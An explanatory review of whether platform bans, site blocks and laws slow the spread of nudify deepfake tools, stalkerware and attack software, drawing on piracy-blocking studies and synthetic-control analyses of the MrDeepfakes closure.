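# Do platform bans slow the spread of open-source misuse tools?

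## The tools, the kinds of ban, and what slower spread would mean

A platform ban is a decision by a host, store, forum or service provider to stop carrying a tool, a community or a kind of content. Since at least 2018, websites, code hosts and app stores have banned software that people use against others, including programs that make fake sexual images, spy on a partner's phone or break into computers. Much of this software is open source, which means that its makers publish the code and let anyone copy, run and change it. People disagree about how much a ban can achieve and what would count as success. Some expect every added obstacle to turn a few users away, while others expect copies to turn up elsewhere within days.

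### Three families of tool

A deepfake generator makes pictures, video or sound in which a real person appears to do something that never happened. The generators that platforms ban mostly produce synthetic intimate imagery, meaning computer-made sexual images of a real person without their consent. The simplest of them is the nudify tool, an app, site or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Stalkerware is software that someone puts on another person's phone to watch them without their knowledge. Attack software includes exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in another program) and programs that flood a website with traffic until it fails. Much attack software is dual-use, meaning it has lawful uses but people can also harm others with it. For example, security staff run the same exploits that attackers use against their own networks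 to find flaws.

The families differ in who holds the code. Attack software is often open, because defenders want to study it and share it. Stalkerware is mostly closed, and companies sell it by subscription while keeping the code to themselves. Deepfake generators can be open or closed, and many are closed paid services that run on open models. In *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, Murphy (2023) reported that the research company Graphika noticed nudify services took off around the time that developers released several open image models. The operators got the models for free, and some charged customers $9.99 a month. If a hosting company cuts off such a service, its website goes down, but the operator still has the model and can reopen under another name.

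Open and closed tools also seem to have different users. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared six Reddit forums with a long-running discussion on the anonymous message board 4chan between June and November 2025. The downloadable nudify model mentioned most on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit, where promotion of commercial nudify products was more common. So a ban on models and a ban on apps probably reach different people.

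### Weights, LoRAs, repositories and forks

An AI image model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model can turn a description or a photo into a convincing picture. If the developer publishes the file containing the finished weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it and run it on their own machine without an account. The developer cannot see what users make with it or switch off their copies.

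A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that adapts an image model to a subject, such as one person's face. For example, if one layer of the model is a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, retraining it in full would produce a new table of the same size, about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA instead stores two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the software uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, 128 times fewer. LoRAs are therefore easy to share, and they are also easy to replace, since Medeiros and colleagues note that 20 training images can be enough. In the 4chan discussion, they counted 156 LoRAs aimed at 141 female celebrities. However, a LoRA only works with a base model, which is much harder to ban because it is usually a general-purpose model with many lawful users.

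Programmers keep a project's code in a repository on a hosting site such as GitHub. A fork is another user's copy of the repository on the same site, and a mirror is a copy of a file on another host. People make forks and mirrors for ordinary reasons, to try out a change or to guard against an outage, so a popular project has many copies before anyone considers banning it. Users upload and download AI models and add-ons on model-sharing sites, the best known of which are Civitai and Hugging Face.

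### What a platform can withdraw

When a forum closes a community, members lose a meeting place, tutorials and the people who answered beginners' questions, but the tool itself may be hosted elsewhere. When a code host deletes a repository, or a model-sharing site deletes a model, the usual download disappears, but people can still discuss the tool. When an app store removes an app, it stops new installations from that store but does not necessarily disable copies already on people's phones. The Tech Transparency Project (2026), in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*, reported that nudify apps the two companies had removed still worked on its test phones.

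Other companies can restrict a tool indirectly. A hosting company can stop serving a site, a payment company can stop processing its sales, and an advertising network or search engine can stop sending it customers. These measures work against websites and paid services, but they are much less effective against a file that volunteers share for free.

A platform may also adopt a ban on one date and enforce it on another. Apple and Google both had rules against nudify apps in October 2026, when the Tech Transparency Project found that test accounts for a 13-year-old could access 135 of them. Apple tightened its rules the next month but said the old ones already excluded such apps, as Tsai (2026) noted in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*. Comparing downloads before and after a rule change may therefore measure the effect of the announcement rather than of enforcement.

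The main bans and removals up to November 2026 are these:

- February 2018: Reddit closed r/deepfakes, the forum that gave deepfakes their name.
- July 2019: GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a nudify program that its maker had withdrawn in June.
- October 2020: Google's Play store began to apply a rule against stalkerware.
- March 2021: GitHub removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server.
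- December 2023: Meta began to block searches for words associated with nudify apps, and Murphy reported that TikTok had already blocked "undress".
- May 2025: MrDeepfakes, a large site for deepfake pornography, closed after a service provider dropped it, and Civitai banned models of real people.
- July 2026: San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google letters about 13 apps, according to Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action against*. Apple then removed several nudify apps, as Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.
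- November 2026: Apple removed 19 apps that hid sexual deepfake tools behind ordinary features, a step that AppleInsider reported in *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026).

### From availability to harm

A tool causes harm in four steps: someone offers it (availability), someone else gets it (acquisition), that person uses it, and the use hurts somebody. Most bans act directly on availability, and their effect can weaken at each later step. People who already have a copy keep it, and people who fail to get one tool may settle for another. If a few determined users do most of the damage, a ban may deter other users but not them.

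Researchers tend to measure whichever step leaves a public trace. The count of 135 apps measures availability. The Tech Transparency Project also put total downloads of those apps at 5.5 billion, which measures acquisition, but a running total cannot show whether removing any of them had an effect. Web traffic falls between the two steps, since a visitor may leave without making an image. Graphika counted 24 million visitors to nudify sites in September 2023, according to Murphy's report.

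Use of these tools is mostly invisible, especially when they are open and run on a private computer. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted new posts, new contributors and new requests on sites that host synthetic intimate imagery. These counts are good measures of sharing and of demand for images, but they only weakly indicate how many people have the software. If a few prolific makers supply a whole forum, downloads of the tool could halve while the number of posts stays the same.

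Harm is the hardest to count. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 known victims. These are only the cases that came to light, and as Murphy pointed out, many victims never find out that the images exist. Finding that a ban removed the tools from a store does not establish whether people used them less, and steady posting on a forum does not prove that downloads did not fall.

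### Gone, fewer or later

Arguments about bans often confuse three claims: that the tool disappeared, that fewer people got it, and that people got it later. The first is nearly always false for open tools, since a single surviving copy refutes it. It is also a poor test of a ban, because a tool can survive where most would-be users never find it. The other two claims are about people rather than copies, and testing them requires a comparison with what would have happened without the ban.

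A hypothetical example shows how easily delaying people can be confused with stopping them. A tool gains 100 new users a week until a ban after week 10 cuts the rate to 20 a week for ten weeks. By week 20 it has 1,200 users instead of the 2,000 it would have had. A researcher who stops counting then sees the same numbers whether the ban stopped the other 800 people or only delayed them. Suppose fresh copies then spread and the rate returns to 100. At week 60 the tool has 5,200 users instead of 6,000, and 800 people have gone without it. But if those 800 also get the tool gradually over those forty weeks, the rate is 120 and the total reaches 6,000, as it would have without the ban.

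The value of a delay depends on the tool. Delaying an exploit by a few weeks can matter a great deal, because the owners of vulnerable machines can install a patch in the meantime. The same delay helps much less against a nudify tool, because people have no similar way to protect their photographs.

A ban's effect is also hard to measure because of displacement, in which activity moves elsewhere instead of stopping. If the 80 users a week who vanish from one site go to another, a study of the first site will show a steep fall even though the total hasn't changed. A ban has slowed a tool's spread if fewer people had the tool at a given date than would have had it without the ban, counting all the places where people could get it or a close substitute. Few studies can cover all of those places.

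### The law around the bans

Platforms now consider statutes when they make these decisions, which makes it harder to tell the effect of a ban from the effect of a law. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including computer-generated ones, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and the President signed it on 19 May. The criminal part took effect at once, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. Neither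 the criminal ban nor the removal duty covers the tools, so the Act does not require a code host to take down a nudify program that it carries without any images.

Law in England and Wales goes further. Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence since 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of such images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which looks wide enough to include a LoRA or a file of weights. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the supplier offers it for that use, so it is less certain whether the offence covers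 general-purpose image models. A host that stores a user's upload commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it does. Medeiros and colleagues complained that existing laws overlook the tools and leave the people who distribute them undeterred. The first part of that complaint no longer holds in England and Wales.

Accounts of the EU ban give different dates, largely because European law separates entry into force from application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, but its clauses on nudify tools apply only from 2 December 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) gives the December date as the ban's entry into force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the same regulation sets 2 December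 2027 for some of the rules on high-risk AI systems, and the two December dates are easy to confuse.

Under the regulation, a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images, without significant technical modification, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system to make such images. If people get around the safeguards, the corrective steps the provider must take depend partly on how it released the system. The preamble gives open-source releases as its example, presumably because nobody can recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

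Fines run up to €35 million or seven per cent of worldwide turnover. Nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December, the day the ban took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported by NewsIreland.EU. The first day is too early to judge whether the ban will work, but the research also provides a baseline from October of more than 38 million visits to the sites worldwide, over six million of them from the EU.

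## Why a ban might slow a tool, and why it might not

### What a ban takes away

Most people who might use a tool will not search for it for long. If the usual link is dead and no site recommends a replacement, some will give up, even though the tool still exists. Reddit created a rough test of this when it quarantined two communities, r/TheRedPill in September 2018 and r/The_Donald in June 2019. A quarantined community stays open, but Reddit puts a warning page in front of it and leaves it out of search results and recommendations. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues compared the six months before each quarantine with the six months after, using 100 other communities as controls in each case, in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020). The influx of new users fell by 79.5% at r/TheRedPill and by 58% at r/The_Donald. Posting by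 existing members halved in r/TheRedPill but barely changed in r/The_Donald.

A tool spreads by gaining newcomers, so these numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants to slow one. But bans may work better against forums than against tools, because people often join a forum after coming across it by chance, while someone who already wants a nudify tool will probably search harder.

A ban can also cut users off from help and updates. Open-source programs often depend on other software that keeps changing, so if a project loses its maintainers, old copies may stop working. This takes months or years, so download counts from the first few weeks after a ban won't show it.

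Loss of income matters when someone runs the tool as a business. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) reports that kino.to, a German site that collected links to pirated films, earned an estimated €150,000 a month from advertising. Its owners obtained links, rewarded uploaders and enforced minimum quality standards, which few people would keep doing unpaid.

### What works against it

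Police seized kino.to, a pirate streaming site, in June 2011, and the aftermath shows most of the ways a ban can fail. Aguiar and colleagues compared the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany with that of 15,000 people in France, Italy and the UK, where almost nobody used the site. Before the closure, kino.to received 79% of German visits to pirate streaming sites. Afterwards, its former users cut their visits to all such sites by only 27%, and part of that fall disappeared after five weeks. Across all the Germans in the sample, the fall was 4.5%. Over the next six months, an existing rival, a new site and a group of 17 smaller ones each took about a third of the market. Kino.to was easy to replace because it had stored hardly any films itself. The films were still on other hosts, and a new site only had to link to them.

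Communities are harder to relocate than files, because a community has to bring its members along, while one person can upload a file again. Reddit banned five communities in 2015, and *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) summarises research showing that members' replacement communities on Reddit did not succeed and that rival platforms struggled to offer the same variety.

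News of a ban can also attract new users. Germans who had never visited kino.to but read news about its closure then increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. The increase came mainly from articles that named other sites or told readers they had nothing to fear from the law. This group included only 100 people, and people who click on such articles may already be curious about piracy, so the 35% could overstate the effect of the news. Chandrasekharan and colleagues looked for a similar publicity effect in the Reddit quarantines but instead found the steep falls in new users. Removing a tool quietly probably carries less of this risk than announcing the removal.

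### How large a fall, and how long a delay

A simple model combines most of these forces. Suppose that *N* people a month would get a tool without a ban, and that a share *s* of them would get it through the host that bans it. After the ban, a fraction *r* of those people find the tool elsewhere. The number of new users a month is then *N*(1 − *s*) + *Nsr*, so the ban reduces it by a fraction *s*(1 − *r*).

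The numbers that follow are illustrative. If the host carried 80% of the traffic (*s* = 0.8) and *r* = 0.7, the ban cuts total traffic by 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%.

If demand is growing, the same fall amounts to a delay. Suppose demand doubles every year. After *t* years the tool gains 0.76 × 2^*t* times as many users a month as it did just before the ban, and it is back to its old rate when that expression equals 1. Solving for *t* gives ln(1/0.76)/ln 2, which is 0.40 years, or just under five months. For any doubling time *D* the delay is

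*D* × ln(1/(1 − *s*(1 − *r*)))/ln 2.

If demand doubles every three months, the ban delays the tool's spread by only about five weeks. If demand is flat, the monthly number stays 24% lower as long as *s* and *r* stay the same.

That delay applies to how fast new people get the tool. The total number of people who have it falls behind the no-ban total more slowly, because everyone who downloaded the tool before the ban still has it. If demand had been doubling every year since before the ban, the total a year after the ban would be 12% lower than without the ban, a delay of about two months.

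The weakest assumption is that *r* stays the same. Right after a ban, few people know where else to look, but then someone posts a new link and others share it. If *r* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the fall shrinks from 24% to 8% and the delay from nearly five months to about six weeks. The partial recovery after kino.to closed fits this pattern. The model also leaves out publicity. If news of the ban brings in extra users equal to 10% of the usual number, the fall is 14% instead of 24%.

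The kino.to figures give a rough idea of what *r* can be. The site received 79% of all visits to pirate streaming sites, so its own users must have made at least that share of their visits there. Their total visits to such sites fell by only 27%, so they must have replaced between 66% and 73% of the lost visits. But these were repeat visits by experienced users, and a beginner looking for a tool for the first time may well be less likely to find a replacement.

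### Why erasing a tool is harder than slowing it

If 20 independent copies of a tool exist and hosts remove each one with probability 0.9, the chance that they remove all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance that at least one survives is therefore about 88%, and on average two survive. To push the chance of a survivor below 5%, hosts would have to remove each copy with a probability of more than 99.7%. These numbers are also illustrative, but in general hosts must remove every copy to erase a tool, and each new copy makes that less likely.

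Real copies are not independent. If one company hosted all 20 and removed either all or none of them, the chance that at least one survived would be 10% instead of 88%. Hosting is often concentrated. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, studied Piracy Shield, an Italian system for blocking illegal football streams, and found 58% of the blocked internet addresses on 15 networks. Dependence between copies can also make erasure harder. A removal may prompt users to upload more, as re-uploads after the Civitai ban illustrate, so the number of copies is no longer fixed at 20.

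Survival alone does not keep *r* high, though: the quarantined Reddit communities survived completely and still lost most of their new arrivals.

### One site or many

Under the model, closing many hosts at once should also have more effect than closing one. It raises *s*, because the ban covers more routes to the tool, and lowers *r*, because the places people would have tried next are closed too. For example, if *s* rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and *r* drops from 0.7 to 0.4, the fall grows from 24% to 57%.

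Britain's blocks on film piracy sites are the best-known test of this idea. Courts ordered the country's six main internet providers, with 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The blocks stopped the providers' customers from reaching certain addresses but did not remove any films from the internet. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) used records from a company that tracks the browsing of paid volunteers. The company supplied data on 24,620 people for the 2014 blocks, but only totals for ten groups of users for the two earlier rounds.

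The blocks applied to every customer, so there was no unaffected control group. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. The blocks did not affect people who never visited the sites, so changes in their browsing show roughly what would have happened anyway. If heavy users change their browsing just after the blocks and light users do not, the blocks are the likely cause. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

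All three rounds of blocking cut visits to the blocked sites by around 80% or more. After the 2012 block, people who had used The Pirate Bay heavily went to other torrent sites, which help users download files from each other, and made more use of VPNs, services that hide which country a user is in. They did not turn to paid streaming for more than a month. After the later blocks, affected users made more visits to paid services such as Netflix, by 8% in 2013 and 7–12% in 2014. These increases are small in absolute terms. The 2014 increase was roughly one extra visit per person every four to six months.

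The 2014 blocks also reduced visits to piracy sites that remained open. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier analysis by Smith, estimated a 22% drop in total piracy among affected users. The 2020 paper gives no figure for the drop at unblocked sites, because heavy users' visits there had already begun to decline before the blocks.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference in effect between blocking one site and blocking many to the effort of searching. When sites were blocked in 2013, visits fell at cyberlockers, which store files, but not at torrent sites. Search effort could explain this because some of the blocked sites had led people to files on cyberlockers, whereas fear of the law should have reduced visits to both. This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, since heavy users were already moving towards torrent sites before the blocks. *Do Search Engines Influence Media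 Piracy?* (Sivan, Smith and Telang, 2019) provides better evidence that search effort matters. In a randomised experiment, the researchers made pirate links to films less prominent in search results, and people watched more of those films legally.

The comparison between rounds has a further weakness, because the number of blocked sites was not the only thing that changed between 2012 and 2014. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012, and by 2014 it was a better-established alternative for people who gave up on piracy. Later studies in other countries help address this weakness. Danaher, Sivan, Smith and Telang repeated the analysis for India and Brazil in a 2024 working paper, which TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) examined what 2,557 Brazilian internet users did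 after police closed MegafilmesHD, the country's most visited piracy site, in 2015.

| Event | Sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to paid or legal services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, June 2011 (closure) | 1 | Up | No significant overall change |
| UK, 2012 | 1 | Up at torrent sites | No lasting change |
| UK, November 2013 | 19 | Down at cyberlockers, no fall at torrent sites | Up 8% |
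| UK, November 2014 | 53 | Down | Up 7–12% |
| Brazil, November 2015 (closure) | 1 | Up 20% at similar sites | Netflix up 6% |
| India, December 2019 | 380 | No significant rise | Up 8.1% |
| India, September 2020 | 173 | No significant rise | Up 3.1% |
| Brazil, July 2021 | 174 | Up | Up 5.2% |

Closing many sites has raised legal viewing every time, while closing one has had mixed results. But the effect does not grow steadily with the number of sites. Blocking 380 in India did about as much as blocking 19 in Britain. The number of familiar alternatives left open probably matters more than the number closed. MegafilmesHD was harder to replace than most single sites because it had a Portuguese interface and Brazilian films. After kino.to closed in Germany, people who had also used other pirate sites increased their visits to those sites more than people who had used only kino.to.

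Nearly all of these results cover only a few months. The British study stopped three months after each round, and Danaher told TorrentFreak that tracking companies struggle to follow the same people for longer. TorrentFreak also mentions an Italian study, covering more than two dozen sites, in which the effects faded. The Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for site blocking, has recently given about $1 million a year to the research centre behind the British, Indian and Brazilian studies. Danaher says the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds.

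Acting against many hosts at once also raises the risk of targeting the wrong ones. Italy's Piracy Shield system requires internet providers to block an address within 30 minutes of a complaint. In February 2024, one block cut off more than 40,000 websites that shared an address with the target, and that October another disrupted Google Drive for hours. Rushed action against many code hosts could similarly take down dual-use software that defenders rely on.

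### Where the comparison with piracy fails

A block repeatedly hinders people who pirate films because they keep coming back for new ones, whereas someone who downloads an open nudify model needs to find it only once. Blocking piracy sites is therefore a better guide to blocking nudify websites, which users must revisit for every image, than to banning models that run on a private computer.

Film pirates can also switch to legal services. Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, credit markets rather than enforcement with reducing copyright infringement. Some attack tools have legal substitutes, but no lawful service offers fake nudes of a classmate without her consent. A user who cannot find a tool for making them can only give up or keep looking, and the piracy studies do not show how many people would do each.

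Replacing a large film archive is also expensive. The file-storage site Megaupload held more than 25 petabytes when the authorities closed it, and Danaher and colleagues cite research that found studios' digital revenue rose 6.5–8.5% afterwards. A code repository or a LoRA is far smaller, and one person with a copy can put it back online. So even deleting the original from its main host may have an effect more like blocking The Pirate Bay than closing Megaupload.

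A platform ban is stronger than a British site block in one respect. When a host deletes a file, users in every country lose that download, and a VPN does not restore it. But no single court order covers 98% of the places that might carry a misuse tool, and each host usually decides for itself whether to remove it.

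## Studies with a comparison group: closing deepfake and harassment communities

MrDeepfakes was the largest website for sexual deepfakes of celebrities until it closed on 5 May 2025. It combined a video site with a forum where members commissioned videos and taught each other how to make them. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public pages in late 2023 and counted 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views. Only 1,880 users had uploaded videos, and 657 of them had supplied over 95% of the videos. Beginners could get help quickly. Members replied to about 80% of question threads, typically within a few hours, and accounts less than 45 days old had opened 39% of those threads.

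The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, one week before MrDeepfakes lost a service provider and closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether people then shared fewer synthetic intimate images on other sites. Because the vote and the closure were so close together, they treated them as one event, dated to the vote.

### How a synthetic control works

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts on three sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, and 23 of those weeks came after the vote. One site is 4chan, where people use the Adult Requests board to ask others to find or make sexual images. The researchers do not name the other two, to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum with a section for fakes, AI images and deepfakes. On Website B, users upload sets of pictures and choose tags for them, including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and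 "Celebrities". For these two sites, the researchers also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unaffected groups that researchers use to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the event. Here the groups were other pornographic sections of the same site, such as Website A's section for webcam performers. If *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the weekly posts in those sections, the researchers look for weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that make the sum

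*w*₁*Y*₁ + *w*₂*Y*₂ + …

match the deepfake section as closely as possible in the weeks before the event. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The researchers then apply the same weights to the weeks after the event. The gap between the actual number of posts and this sum is the estimated effect.

Suppose a deepfake section has 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before a ban, while a second section has 80, 90 and 100 and a third has 160, 170 and 180. A weighted average of the second and third sections, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, matches the deepfake section's count in each week. In the first week, for example, 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 160 = 100. If the second and third sections have 100 and 200 posts in the week after the ban, the same weights give an estimate of 125 posts for the deepfake section had there been no ban. If it gets 165, the gap is +40.

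The match is never exact with real data. The method also works only if the event doesn't affect the comparison sections, and if nothing else at about the same time affects the deepfake section but not the others.

### Placebo tests and the smallest possible p-value

Any section of a forum can drift away from its synthetic control by chance. To see how unusual the deepfake sections were, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had targeted it. Each time, they divided the average squared gap between the section and its control after the event by the average before it. A high ratio means that the section followed its control closely before the event and then departed from it. Because the gaps are squared, a steep fall would rank as high as a steep rise.

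The p-value is the deepfake section's rank divided by the number of sections ranked. If the event had no effect, the deepfake section would still come first among ten about one time in ten. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.100 with ten sections and 0.020 with 51, however large the gap is. The number of sections varies from test to test because the researchers left out those with sparse data or a poor match before the event.

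| Site and section | Weekly measure | Average gap | Rank | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes, AI and deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes, AI and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
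| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The gap on Website A is nearly half of the section's average weekly posts over the whole study. It is about a third on 4chan and about a ninth in Website B's AI category. Five first places out of seven are unlikely to be due to chance, although the counts of posts and contributors on the same site tend to move together, so they are not independent evidence.

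The 4chan result is the weakest of the five. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark it as significant because its p-value, 0.100, was the smallest possible, but it would fail the usual 5% test. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. The Adult Requests board had been below its synthetic control until then, and overtook it while the whole site was recovering. Some boards may simply have regained users faster than others.

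The 3,294 figure also includes every reply. Threads on the board average about 12 posts, so the gap corresponds to roughly 280 extra threads a week. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic intimate images. At that rate, about 240 of the extra threads would be requests.

On Website B, a change in tagging could account for part of the result. Users choose their own tags, so someone who switched from tagging fakes "Celebrities" to tagging them "AI-generated" would lower one count and raise the other without posting more. The fall in "Celebrities" is consistent with such a switch but is not statistically significant. The three gaps cannot be added up because a post can have several tags. The researchers dropped the contributor counts for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" because they could not find a synthetic control that matched them before the event.

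No section shows a significant fall. If the vote frightened people who share these images, the effect was too small to detect on these sites over five months. However, the study could not test the Act's removal duty, which was not yet in force, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three sites were taking images down. The authorities have since become more active, seizing the domain names of two more deepfake sites under the Act in June 2026, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026).

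### Did the users come from MrDeepfakes?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other sites. They cite a precedent from 2018, when two large American sex-advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against sex trafficking, and offshore sites gained advertisements and visitors within months. But their data are much stronger evidence that activity did not fall than that it moved.

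One reason for doubt is that Website A began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote and seven before the closure. A second analysis used a start date of 16 March, the deadline for platforms to complete risk assessments under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts and 102.7 contributors a week, but both ratios rose about eightfold, to 634.9 for posts and 201.7 for contributors. The original analysis had counted the weeks from mid-March to late April as "before", even though the section had already begun to diverge. Counting them as "after" made the match in the earlier period much closer, so a break in March fits the data better than one in April.

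The researchers suggest that some users anticipated the American law and changed sites early. That is possible, since Website A seems to ignore removal requests and would suit people who expected more of them. But hardly anyone could have known in March that MrDeepfakes would close in May. The British deadline could also explain the gap between posts of AI images and posts of webcam performers. If a better image generator came out that spring, it could explain the gap too, because it would increase only the posts of AI images.

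The TAKE IT DOWN Act may have affected the comparison sections too. It also covers real intimate images published without consent, and Website A's comparison sections include a very busy one for material from the subscription site OnlyFans. If the law made some people there more cautious, the synthetic control would fall and the deepfake section would seem to rise. The estimated gap could also be too small, if former MrDeepfakes users posted in the comparison sections as well.

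Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, citing Han and colleagues, report that MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over its lifetime. That is roughly 134 a week over about seven years. The extra weekly posts on Website A alone were more than five times that number. If every MrDeepfakes uploader had moved to Website A and kept posting at the old average rate, they would explain less than a fifth of the increase there.

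This comparison is rough because the units do not match. Han and colleagues' 2024 paper reports 42,986 videos and 43,350 forum posts, neither of which matches 48,734. Both counts date from about a year and a half before the closure, and uploads had grown quickly since 2021, so the weekly rate in 2025 was probably well above 134. A video also takes more work than most posts. MrDeepfakes members advised each other to collect 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of a person's face for one deepfake, while a post on Website A may contain a single image.

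The increase on Website A is hard to explain by migration from MrDeepfakes alone. Activity on MrDeepfakes would have had to be more than five times its lifetime average, and every uploader would have had to move to Website A. An extra 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks is also about 2,560 people, more than had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepfakes by late 2023, though anyone who stopped contributing for two months and then returned could be counted twice.

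People who had only watched or commissioned videos are more plausible migrants, because there were far more of them. Some may have started asking for images on 4chan once they could no longer browse a large library. However, 4chan's requests mostly concerned private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates, while MrDeepfakes officially accepted only celebrities. Han and colleagues found that MrDeepfakes enforced this rule badly, but the two sites still seem to have met different demands. The kino.to researchers could follow individuals from one pirate site to the next, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had only totals for each site, so they cannot tell a former MrDeepfakes user from someone who had never visited it.

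The estimates also cover only places where activity was likely to rise after MrDeepfakes closed, so they leave out everything that stopped on MrDeepfakes itself. The number of posts probably rose more elsewhere than it fell there, but the same may not be true of views, realistic videos, or the number of beginners who learned to use the software. Nobody has measured whether people who used to ask technical questions on MrDeepfakes found answers anywhere else.

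### The ban that led to MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes began after an earlier ban. Reddit removed r/deepfakes in February 2018, when the subreddit was about two months old and had more than 90,000 users, according to *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web* (Farokhmanesh, 2018). The first post on MrDeepfakes' forum appeared eight days later. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes how other members and newcomers gathered on 4chan, Telegram, Discord and elsewhere.

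The new forum, MrDeepfakes, was much quieter than the old one, r/deepfakes. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, counted posts on both. MrDeepfakes averaged 724.5 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, about 9.5% of the r/deepfakes peak in January 2018. Its busiest month in that period had 953. One member wrote in August 2018 that the community had lost many people to the bans and might not survive another blow.

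The figures do not establish that the ban cut activity by 90%. There is no comparison group, and January 2018 was an exceptional month because press coverage was drawing many people to a new forum. Interest might have faded without a ban. The count also leaves out activity in the other places people went. Still, for at least two years after the ban, the main successor had far less discussion than the old forum.

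Han and colleagues date the site's growth from 2021, when searches for deepfakes also increased. By July 2024 it was among the 10,000 most popular websites in the world. The growth seems to have come more from videos and viewers than from forum discussion. Timmerman and colleagues had collected just over 26,000 forum posts by August 2021, and Han and colleagues found 43,350 in late 2023. That is roughly 640 new posts a month, no more than before August 2021, although the two teams may have collected posts somewhat differently.

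This history fits a delay better than a lasting reduction, but the length of the delay is unknown. Deepfakes might have spread faster between 2018 and 2021 if Reddit had kept recommending them to its large audience. Or their slow spread may have had little to do with Reddit, because the software was still hard to use.

After the ban, people could also still reach the successor site through YouTube. Timmerman and colleagues looked at 30 deepfake tutorials there and found that 17 linked to the code pages of DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, or its sister program for live video. Those pages sent readers to MrDeepfakes, the successor, for help, so a viewer who had never heard of it could get there in two clicks.

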